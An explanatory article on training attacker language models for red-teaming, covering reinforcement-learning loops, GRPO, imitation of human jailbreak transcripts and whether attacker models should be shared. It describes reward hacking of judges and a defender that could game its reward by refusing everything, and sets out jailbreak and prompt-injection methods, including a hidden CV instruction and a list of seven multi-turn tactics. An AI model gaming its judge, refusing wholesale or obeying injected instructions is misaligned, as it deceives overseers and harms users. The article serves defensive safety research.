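# Training attacker models on human red-team transcripts, and the risks of doing so

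## How an attacker model is trained

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its failures before others do. AI developers do this to language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At first, people did all the attacking. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to make its models behave badly. The dataset released with the paper contains 38,961 of these attacks. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. A transcript is a record of such a conversation, often with a rating.

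Human red-teamers are slow and cost money. OpenAI says in *GPT‑Red* (2026), its announcement of an attacker built for internal use, that human exercises cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks needed to train a sturdier model. Developers therefore use attacker models, which are language models prompted or trained to write attacks on another model, the target. Attacker models are dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm, because an attack works equally well for someone who has no permission to try it.

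### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a school's AI homework tutor might be trained to refuse to give finished answers. If a pupil asks for a short story in which a teacher reads out the answer to question 4, and the tutor writes the story with the answer in it, the pupil's request is a jailbreak.

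In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the instruction diverts the model from the user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The recruiter never sees the instruction, but the model follows it. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no boundary between them. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely fix this weakness.

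*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats. A jailbreak defeats the intent of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats the user's. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses slightly different terms. It calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for instructions that the main user types in to override those of the application's designer.

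The difference affects how easy it is to tell whether an attack has worked. A person or a model has to read the reply to a jailbreak and judge whether it actually contains the forbidden content. For an injection, a simple program can sometimes check whether the target sent the email or printed the phrase that the attacker wanted.

### The training loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes the basic method. One model, the attacker, writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier identifies the harmful answers. Training then uses the classifier's verdicts to update the attacker.

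Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran a simple version of this training. The attacker is an open model with 14 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For each of 96 goals, which are behaviours the target should refuse, the attacker writes 16 different attacks, so one round produces 1,536 attacks. The target answers every one. A judge, here a classifier, scores each answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The training software then adjusts the attacker's weights to make attacks like the successful ones more probable, and the adjusted attacker writes the next 1,536. Tava's runs lasted 24 rounds.

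None of this requires a look inside the target. As NIST points out, the ability to send the models queries is enough.

Many attacks unfold over several messages, and the training loop can handle these too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees each reply before it writes its next message. The judge, another language model, scores every reply between 0 and 1, and the conversation stops early once a score passes 0.9. Because the judge scores each turn separately, a message that drew a refusal gets almost no credit even if a later one got through. An earlier method had the attacker write all its messages in advance, so it got no practice in responding to the target.

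The target usually stays fixed while the attacker learns. In co-training, also called self-play, the developer trains both, together or in turns, so that each adapts to the other. The target is then called the defender. On harmful goals, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender a reward of one minus the attacker's score. They also include harmless requests and reward the defender for being helpful on them. Without these requests, a defender could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything.

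All of this depends on the judge, which may be a person, a language model, a trained classifier or a few lines of code that search for a phrase. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge's decision from the one it stands in for, which is the decision an expert would make when applying the developer's policy. The two can disagree, and an attacker may find cases where they do during training. Earning the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

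The judge's verdicts are also used to calculate the attack success rate, the number that most papers report. This can mean either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds. If 4 of 16 attacks on a goal succeed, the first measure is 25%, while the second counts the goal as achieved. The gap between the two grows with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no attack wrapped around them, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model. They drew 50 replies to each request, at a setting that makes replies more random, and counted a goal as met if any reply qualified. This gave a success rate of 83%, compared with 31% in an earlier study that used one reply per request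 and a somewhat different judge.

### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

The simplest attacker is an existing model with a suitable prompt. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a one-line prompt, the start of a list of questions to ask someone, to generate half a million distinct questions from a large model. When they put these questions to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, a classifier marked 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444, as offensive. Targets have become much harder to attack since then. Starting from a model that will not refuse also helps less than one might expect. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several models whose safety training had been removed and found that they did not automatically make good attackers. Removing that training makes a model more willing to write attacks, but does not train it to find the ones that work on a particular target.

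Imitation supplies some of that knowledge from examples. It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning: the developer collects attacks and adjusts the model until it makes similar text more probable. For one example attack, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, a_{<t})$$

Here *g* is the goal, *a* is the example attack, *T* is its length in tokens, *a_t* is its *t*-th token, and *a_{<t}* is everything before that token. π_θ is the attacker with weights θ, and π_θ(…) is the probability it gives the actual next token. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a general-purpose training library, uses the same loss for ordinary assistants. If the attacker gives the right next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Training reduces the total loss over all the examples.

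This formula gives every attack the same weight, regardless of its quality or whether it worked, so the attacker can learn what succeeds only from the choice of examples. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions that had already drawn an offensive reply, and went through the set once to preserve variety. A developer with human transcripts could use the ratings to select examples in a similar way.

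Reinforcement learning puts the judge into the training itself. The attacker writes its own attacks, finds out how they scored, and shifts towards what scored well. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g),\; y \sim \tau(\cdot \mid a)}\big[\, r(g, y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid g)\big)\big]$$

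The first term is the expected judge score. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and its subscript lists what is averaged over: a goal *g* drawn from the collection of goals *G*, an attack *a* drawn from the attacker, and a reply *y* drawn from the target, written τ. The judge's score for that reply is *r(g, y)*. We average over replies because a target may refuse an attack once and fall for the same words another time. For this reason, *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack's reward as its expected score over the target's possible replies.

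The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the attacker's outputs drift from those of the reference, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model the attacker started as. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over attacks written by the current attacker, of the logarithm of each attack's probability under the attacker divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger β keeps a model near its starting point, while a smaller one leaves it freer to change in ways that increase reward. Tava set β at 0.005.

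Perez and colleagues added the penalty because without it their attacker might have settled on a single high-scoring question. A milder and more common problem is diversity collapse, in which a trained attacker's output narrows to a few kinds of attack. The best-scoring attacker that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of the prompted model.

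Developers often combine the two methods, starting with imitation. In *PsychJail* (2026), a project on attackers that use persuasion over several turns, the attacker learns how to act through imitation and which acts succeed through reinforcement learning. *PsychJail* includes an example in the imitation data if its format is correct and the technique it names is on the project's list. It does not select for success, since that would bias the attacker towards certain tactics before it had tried any on the current target. Perez and colleagues instead began reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on successful attacks. The better choice probably depends on whether the old attacks still work, since starting from them could be a handicap if the target has changed since they were collected.

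In both projects, the imitation-trained model is also the reference in the KL penalty. The examples therefore still influence the attacker after imitation training ends, because the penalty increases as the attacker diverges from the model trained on them. Tava's attacker had no imitation training, and its penalty is for diverging from an ordinary assistant model instead.

### A GRPO update with numbers

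The objective says what to maximise and leaves open how to change the weights. Much recent work on attackers uses group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method before it trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each attempt with the others made for the same goal. The result of that comparison is the attempt's advantage:

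$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *r_i* is the score of attempt *i*, *r̄* is the mean score of its group, and σ is the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 attacks on one goal succeed and score 1, and the other 12 fail and score 0, the mean score is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √((4 × 0.75² + 12 × 0.25²)/16) = 0.433. An attack's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for each success and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. The update makes the tokens of successful attacks more probable and those of failed ones less probable, weighting each attack by its advantage. It also limits the incentive to change any one token's probability in a single round. In Tava's setup, that incentive ends once the probability has moved by 20% in the favoured direction.

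The same arithmetic for other groups of 16:

| Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

A single success on a hard goal gets more than twice the weight of each success in a group with four successes. The model learns nothing from the groups in the top and bottom rows, where every attack fails or every attack succeeds, because every score equals the mean. As written, the formula then divides zero by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero, and Tava adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which has the same effect.

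Attacks often have an advantage of zero. Tava's records of three earlier runs cover 110,592 attacks, about a quarter of which succeeded, much as in the worked example. Only 82,240 had a nonzero advantage. The other 28,352 took as much compute per attack to generate and judge, but the attacker learned nothing from them.

It also makes the start of training difficult, since a new attacker facing a strong target may fail at every attempt. Imitation helps by producing an attacker that occasionally succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues use another remedy, a second score for whether the attack sticks to the goal, follows its assigned strategy and makes sense, so sixteen failed attacks can still receive different scores. They normalise the two scores separately before adding them, because otherwise the one that varies less would have little effect on the total.

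### Attacks that never come up

GRPO can only compare attacks that the attacker has written. Tava's 24 rounds produce 36,864 attacks. Suppose some style of attack would beat the target every time, but the attacker produces it only once in a million tries. The chance that it appears during the run is under 4%, unless updates made for other reasons make it more likely. If it never appears, the success rate does not reflect it, and the results can't be used to train a defender against it. Training the attacker on a single human transcript containing that style could raise the odds considerably.

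Perez and colleagues said that their method would not find every failure, and NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could achieve. Nasr and colleagues measured how large this error can be by fitting attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them were prompting methods meant to stop injections. Their attack success rate was as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed list of attacks, so a developer who tested only with that list would have found almost nothing to patch. When the attacks came from a search that adapted to the defence, the rate was above 95% for both.

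## Four views on trained attackers and who should hold them

If only attackers that adapt can show how weak a defence is, developers need them. Practitioners disagree about whether to rely mainly on trained models or mainly on people. They also disagree about whether the strongest attacker models should be available only to their makers and a few approved users, or to anyone who wants to test a system.

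How much to rely on trained attackers and who should hold them are separate questions. OpenAI wants attacker models to do much of the searching, and it keeps its best one to itself. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, also favour trained attackers, but they published their training code. Hardly anyone proposes dropping either human red-teamers or automation.

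### Trained attackers should do most of the searching

The argument starts with speed. OpenAI says human exercises take so long to design and run that they limit how quickly it can find new kinds of failure and build safeguards against them. Zhang-Wei Hong, a graduate student who led early work on an automated method, told MIT CSAIL that lengthy testing "is not going to be sustainable" for models that developers want to update often. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a similar problem in security testing generally, which needs skilled staff and a lot of planning before any attack begins.

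The attack surface has also grown. A browser agent reads emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. A human team can try only a small share of the possible attacks by hand.

Training a defender also takes many attacks. In a single run of a small experiment, Tava's attacker model wrote almost as many as Anthropic's crowdworkers produced for the 2022 dataset. Many of the model's attacks may be near-copies of each other, so the count may overstate its useful output, but a developer can start another run soon after.

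Attacker models can also improve in a way that a human team can't. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, gives three reasons for training attackers by reinforcement learning:

- A serious injection may have to steer the agent through dozens of steps before an email goes out or money moves. The attacker learns only at the end whether it worked, and reinforcement learning can cope with rewards that come late and rarely.
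- The attacker starts as a frontier model, so a better base model gives a better attacker.
- More computing power buys more attempts. The process also resembles what a determined human attacker does, which is to try something, look at the result and build on what worked.

The second reason matters most over time. If models keep getting harder to fool, human testers may fall behind, while an attacker model built from the same technology might keep up. OpenAI describes this as a flywheel, in which today's models help make tomorrow's more robust. This depends on skill at attacking growing about as fast as resistance to attack, which a better base model doesn't guarantee.

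A developer's own attacker also has advantages over outsiders. It can practise against the real defences with far more computing power than most criminals have. OpenAI let its attacker see the target's full reasoning, which the company hides from users. OpenAI hopes to find and patch each weakness before anyone else notices it. If outsiders find one first, OpenAI can feed their techniques into the same process.

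Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) want people to stay central to red teaming, but in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* they also give another argument for automation. Red-teamers spend their days drawing out and reading distressing material, and some suffer psychological harm from it. A model can do that work without anyone having to read all of the material.

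Support also comes from outside the large developers. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied users of a hacking-practice site run by their security company, Dreadnode. They conclude that people should devise the strategy and programs should carry it out thoroughly. In their data, automation means that a user sent attacks by program, with or without a trained attacker model. The study therefore supports automating the search more than any particular way of training an attacker.

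### People should stay at the centre

Microsoft's AI red team drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products, including that automation can help cover more of the range of risks and that the human element is crucial. Several of the other lessons help explain why people are crucial. Testers need to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. They can break a system without computing gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter a model's output. Red teaming also differs from safety benchmarking, because benchmarks measure how often a model fails in ways somebody has already thought of and don't reveal new kinds of failure.

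The team's founder adds in a column for SC Media that "traditional security exploits still rule". A model trained to write persuasive messages would probably miss an ordinary software flaw in the product around its target. The founder also stresses that the work requires a range of people, including life scientists and social scientists as well as technical experts.

One job for people is to decide what counts as a failure. They have to do this before training starts, because an attacker model pursues whatever its judge rewards. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the data company Scale AI, argues that no single definition of harmful output fits every product. A model that helps novelists might reasonably write scenes that a children's maths tutor should refuse. A picture of two people kissing could be innocent or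 malicious, depending on who they are and why someone wants it.

People may also be better at thinking of new attacks. Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that human attackers are often the most effective because they bring creativity and knowledge of the subject, especially when a defence changes or depends on context, or when a system is too complex for the automated methods of the time. This no longer holds as a general rule, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than human testers in one prompt-injection test.

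However, GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and has limited reach with injections hidden in images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI says human testers will keep covering both. The first weakness is a problem for testing chatbots. Wang and colleagues want chatbot testers to prioritize multi-message attacks over single-message ones, partly because models trained to resist single-message attacks remained highly vulnerable to multi-message ones. Still, these are the limits of one model in mid-2026, and a developer might remove them through training.

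A more lasting argument is that attacker models need people to get them started. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, one practitioner says that at the "cold-start", before a field has any data or templates, experts from many disciplines must supply the first examples and principles, which developers then use to train automated tools. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a paper on building test sets for language models, likewise calls human input indispensable because automated attacks have limited creativity and coverage.

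A learned attacker can rely heavily on material from people, as does a system built by researchers at the US bank Capital One. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the system draws on a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. A small network learns which combination of this existing material to try next.

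Zhang and colleagues are more worried about what automation does to the people who remain. They compare red teaming with content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from online platforms. As posts multiplied, platforms turned to automation to save money and review more, and expected moderators to keep up without more support. Many moderators left, and some sued. The automated systems also made mistakes that someone with local knowledge might have caught. They took down pictures of women breastfeeding, and Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Zhang and colleagues fear that in red teaming, too, people with local knowledge will be replaced by a method that works only passably everywhere.

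The comparison with moderation works better for missed failures than for other mistakes. A person loses their post when a moderation system wrongly flags it, while a failed attack in a test only uses a little computing time. A missed failure can hurt people in both cases, and staff who no longer do the attacking may be worse at noticing what the machine has missed. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest automation that makes red-teamers better at their jobs. For example, a tool could write variations on an expert's attack, or alter disturbing images so that a tester can identify the content without seeing it in full.

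Finally, someone has to interpret the results. Wang and colleagues point out that a team that tries only one jailbreak, and succeeds, will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 that don't work, the rate falls to 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable. They add that a single answer with instructions for a bioweapon may matter more than a hundred minor violations, and an average hides this. But human review will get harder to staff. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warned that people would need increasingly specialised knowledge to judge the risks in what advanced models write.

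### Strong attackers should be restricted

Most developers try to train harmful skills out of their models, but the purpose of training an attacker model is to give it such skills. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that "the malicious capabilities we specifically train" into it stay out of adversaries' hands. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company considers the model too dangerous to give anyone else access to it.

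In 2024, OpenAI described red-team findings as a possible information hazard, because revealing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse. It recommended strict access controls and responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the affected developer before the public. The case for restricting an attacker model is stronger, because a developer can patch a leaked jailbreak, but someone with the model that produced it can generate another or train the model further against the patched target.

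Releasing the model with built-in limits probably wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues say that anyone with a model's weights should be able to fine-tune it for at least a few steps, and that this is generally enough to break its safeguards. An attacker trained to help only with authorised tests could therefore lose that restriction quickly, and its maker can't recall the released copies.

An attacker model may also be dangerous to models it wasn't trained against. Capital One's system, trained to attack one model, worked on another without retraining. According to Help Net Security, its makers recommend telling model developers about the flaws it finds and sharing the trained weights only with verified researchers. The network is small, with about 2,200 parameters in its simplest form, and its value lies in what it learned in training. A run of 10,000 attempts took between 70 and 120 hours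 of GPU time, so restricting the weights would delay a competent outsider but not stop them.

GPT-Red would be much harder to replace. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text). The company's researchers say they worked on it for more than a year and that others could not easily do the same. If they are right, keeping the weights private denies most offenders a tool they couldn't get elsewhere.

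Keeping an attacker model private also gives its developer the first chance to use it. Fabian (2026), writing as head of Google's red teams in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, says that AI gives defenders powerful new capabilities but also helps their adversaries. A developer that restricts access can still let in trusted outsiders. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI offers a model for cybersecurity work only to approved users.

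### Attackers should be shared

Some researchers publish their methods because they think weak testing has made defences look better than they are. When Wen and colleagues began their work, one openly available model trained to ignore injected instructions had an attack success rate of at most 2% on several benchmarks. They argued that the rate was low because the attacks were poor, not because the model was robust. They write in their ethics statement that their main goal is to raise awareness of the threat. They hope the work will lead to better safeguards and help people test them.

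Outsiders can't easily check how well a model resists attack if only its developer has a strong attacker. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its new models and to measure their resistance to attack. The results may be accurate, but nobody without access to GPT-Red can repeat the measurement. Customers would have more reason to trust the results if an outside group could run an equally strong attack and publish what it found.

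Many companies also build products on models they didn't make. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* says that small companies, individual developers and experts in particular fields increasingly have to red-team their own systems without a large organisation's infrastructure. The original developer can't do all of this testing for them. Wang and colleagues note that a safe model can become dangerous when someone connects it to tools such as a payment system. The maker of a school's homework tutor may be the only one who can test it with the school's files and accounts.

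Wang and colleagues give similar advice to academics, many of whom can't afford expert human red-teamers. They suggest using language models as attackers, which is possible on a university budget because most of the cost is likely to be model query fees. A good attacker model that was free to download would make this even easier.

Critics usually reply that criminals would download a shared attacker too. Supporters of sharing answer that determined criminals can already build their own. Wen and colleagues started with an open model of 8 billion parameters and no example attacks, and ran all their experiments on a single server. If a small research team can build an attacker this way, keeping attackers secret may mostly hinder people who follow the rules.

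Wen and colleagues themselves identify a weakness in this answer. Training requires many queries to the target, and a provider may ban an account that it notices sending thousands of attacks. This is a problem for a criminal but not for a company testing its own product.

What people share therefore matters. Someone who downloads training code still has to query a target, pay for the queries and avoid getting banned. Someone who downloads a trained attacker's weights can skip these steps, at least for targets similar to those it trained on, because another person has already done them. Wen and colleagues' decision to publish code is therefore compatible with the Capital One researchers' advice to restrict weights.

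Developers can also bring in outside testers without publishing an attacker model. Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance on July 27, 2026, according to Security Arsenal's *Operationalizing AI Defense* (2026). Such arrangements help the testers a company invites, but they do less for a small developer checking its own product.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much misuse to risk for the sake of independent testing. Much of it depends on questions that experiments can at least partly answer:

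- What do attacker models learn from human transcripts? If they pick up skills that carry over to new targets, human testers are valuable as teachers even when machines do most of the attacking. If they mainly learn old wording, the transcripts will lose their value as targets improve.
- Can reinforcement learning find attacks that no transcript contains? The more often it does, the weaker the argument that new ideas have to come from people.
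- Why do trained attackers come to repeat themselves? In 2024 OpenAI said that automated red-teamers often reused known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Ten thousand versions of one attack are worth little more than the original.
- Can developers keep the attacks varied without making them weaker? If not, the sheer number of attacks is a poor reason to prefer machines.
- How many of an attacker's successes are real failures of the target? A high score means little if the attacker has learned to fool the judge, and checking by hand uses up the human time that automation was supposed to save.
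- Do trained attackers find more than people do, and do models trained against them also resist attacks from anyone else? A defender that has learned only to stop its sparring partner could still be easy for a person to fool.
- How much would a trained attacker help someone who means harm? The answer depends on what that person could already do with public tools, and on how quickly developers patch what the attacker finds.
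- Which controls would keep attackers from misusing such a model, and what would they cost the outside testers and small developers who need one?

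## What attacker models learn from human transcripts

How much a model can learn by copying human attackers depends on what the transcripts contain. Of two public collections, Anthropic's is large, and its attackers were mostly crowdworkers, who targeted models with few safeguards. Scale AI's is small and comes from professionals attacking models whose makers had strengthened them against attack.

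### Two collections of human attacks

Ganguli and colleagues let Anthropic's crowdworkers largely choose their own attacks, asking them only to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations had four turns or fewer, and workers reported success about 35% of the time.

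About 50 of the 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so a model trained on all of them would mostly copy those workers. Some workers used a template and changed a word or two each time, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. About 70% of the attacks were also against weak targets, with no safety measure stronger than a prompt asking for good behaviour.

The success ratings are unreliable too. Three reviewers gave their own ratings to each of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no. A developer who selects transcripts rated successful for imitation will therefore include many that other people would call failures.

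The reviewers also tagged each transcript by type of harm, such as hate speech or bullying, but not by tactic. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) later used GPT-4 to identify tactics and found an average of 1.77 per attack in a sample of 500 from Anthropic's data, compared with 6.26 in jailbreaks from real chatbot conversations. The gap is partly due to selection, because they had removed plain requests from the real conversations and kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer. Still, Anthropic's workers seem to have asked fairly directly for what they wanted. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, and no examples of a type of role-play attack that Anthropic's own staff had used successfully.

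*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI collected multi-turn jailbreaks from human attackers. Most of the attackers had done pre-release testing on at least three leading language models. Each had up to 30 minutes per goal and could not see colleagues' attempts. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to confirm each success. The released dataset has 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages, an average of 5.4 per conversation.

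For every conversation, the attacker chose one main tactic from a list of seven:

- asking directly
- getting the model to repeat or expand on a harmful statement
- building up to a harmful request through steps that look harmless
- supplying an input designed to produce a particular output
- burying harmful content in harmless text
- demanding a certain format or style
- placing the request in a context such as a story or an emergency.

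The attacker also wrote a note explaining the attack's design and mentioning other ideas they had tried. These notes are the closest thing in either collection to a record of an expert's thinking.

The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, each with a different defence. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. The makers of LAT trained the model while disturbing its internal activity, and those of DERTA trained it to refuse even partway through an answer. The attackers worked through 240 goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The success rates below are shares of goals:

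| Defence | Human attackers | At least one of six automated attacks | Human successes that mainly used a direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 40 of 124 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 26 of 181 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 111 of 211 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its makers' figure) | 51 of 169 |

Li and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as a contest between people and machines. The people could send several messages, while each automated attack had only one. The people had a time limit, and the programs had a limit on computing power or number of steps. Some programs also had access to the model's internals. The results still fit Wang and colleagues' warning about multi-message attacks. About 92% of human successes on HarmBench took more than one message, so a model that copies these attackers has to learn how to respond to the target as well as how to start the conversation.

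### Learning to write the next message

A small attacker in garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, is a simple example of this kind of imitation. Most of garak's tests send prompts in a fixed order. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, explain that a fixed plan covers only a little of what people might type, so they added an attacker that reacts to the target's replies. The documentation page garak's *Responsive auto-prompt* describes how to train one on Anthropic's transcripts:

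1. Run a ready-made toxicity detector over the target's replies.
2. For each reply that the detector flags, collect the human messages that led up to it.
3. Pair each of those messages with the reply that came just before it. Pair the opening message with an empty prompt.
4. Leave out the toxic reply itself.
5. Fine-tune GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to produce the human message when given the earlier reply.

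Suppose a person sends three messages and the third reply is toxic. The conversation gives three training pairs. The model learns to write the first message with no earlier reply, the second message from the first reply, and the third message from the second reply. Training uses the ordinary imitation loss, and the target's last reply takes the place of the goal.

The trained model opens a conversation and, after each answer from the target, writes what a person might have said next. It has learned some of the patterns in these conversations, such as how people follow up after a refusal. However, training on transcripts has several weaknesses as a way to copy red-teamers' skill.

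The training pairs contain no goal, so nobody can direct the attacker toward a particular failure. Each pair also includes only the latest reply, so the attacker can't easily learn a plan that spans several messages. Training gives every message in a chosen conversation equal weight, including any that achieved nothing.

The detector also narrows what the attacker learns. It finds toxic language but might miss a polite answer explaining how to cheat someone. In Anthropic's data, attacks seeking "non-violent unethical behavior" such as lying and cheating succeeded often compared with the other common types, possibly because they were subtler.

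A more basic problem is that the attacker is trained only on conversations that worked. If 60% of successful conversations begin with flattery, and so do 60% of failed ones, the attacker will learn to begin with flattery even though it makes no difference. To learn which messages cause success, it would need to compare successful messages with failed ones, as reinforcement learning does.

### What a transcript does not record

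Anthropic released failed conversations, so garak's developers could use them, but Scale's dataset includes only successes. If one of Scale's attackers had only partial success, a second person started over, and the dataset omits the first attempt. The notes include some rejected ideas, but a note that an idea failed is much less informative than the conversation in which it failed.

Even a complete transcript of a successful attack can leave out most of the work behind it. In a survey by Li and colleagues, one attacker described using early questions to find out what set off a defence, then starting a new conversation with that knowledge. To someone who reads only the second conversation, the attacker seems to know in advance what to avoid. A model that imitates that conversation may learn to avoid the same things with every target, but not how to find out what a new target reacts to.

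Scale's released transcripts also lack the target's replies, which Li and colleagues removed as a precaution, so nobody can build garak's training pairs from them directly. A developer could send the human messages to another model and record its replies, but the later human messages might not make sense as responses to them.

Human transcripts also lack the attacker's reasoning, and developers have tried to fill it in. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed a language model existing jailbreaks and asked it to write the thinking that might lead to such an attack. Asking an untrained attacker model to think first did not improve its success, but thinking helped considerably after they fine-tuned an attacker on the examples with this reasoning. The generated reasoning may bear little relation to what the people who wrote the jailbreaks thought, but it seems to have given the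 model a usable way of planning.

Knowledge of the target is harder to reconstruct, because a transcript records the attacker's choice of method but not the comparison with other targets that led to it. The professionals in Li and colleagues' survey compared each defence with others they had attacked, and some of their favourite methods failed on a new one. One person had relied heavily on one trick against CYGNET and found that it almost never worked against LAT. The table above also suggests that the right method depends on the target. Direct requests account for more than half of the successes against DERTA but only about one in seven against LAT.

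Subject knowledge can also matter. Li and colleagues asked attackers without technical biosecurity experience to recover sensitive biology knowledge from a model trained to forget it. They found this difficult in 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit. After 240 hours in total, the attackers had succeeded on 51% of 43 questions. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need expertise in the field to do better. A model could hardly learn that expertise from the transcripts of people who lack it.

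### Borrowing the tactics without copying the conversations

Developers can also use human material as a starting point and let models write the attacks. In MART, a method that Ge, Zhou and colleagues described in 2023, people supply seed prompts. An attacker model writes similar prompts, the target model answers them, and the prompts that draw unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker's next round. People influence the first round most, because in later rounds the attacker learns increasingly from its own successful prompts.

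WildTeaming, a method by Jiang and colleagues, analyzes a much larger amount of human material. The researchers filtered two public collections of chatbot conversations down to about 16,850 prompts, then read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the basic request in each of the prompts from the tactics around it and named any tactics not on the list. This produced about 105,000 instances of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

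To make an attack, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and asks an ordinary language model to apply them to a plain harmful request. Filters then remove results that have drifted off topic or become harmless. WildTeaming doesn't train the attacker model, which takes its list of tactics from humans but supplies the wording itself.

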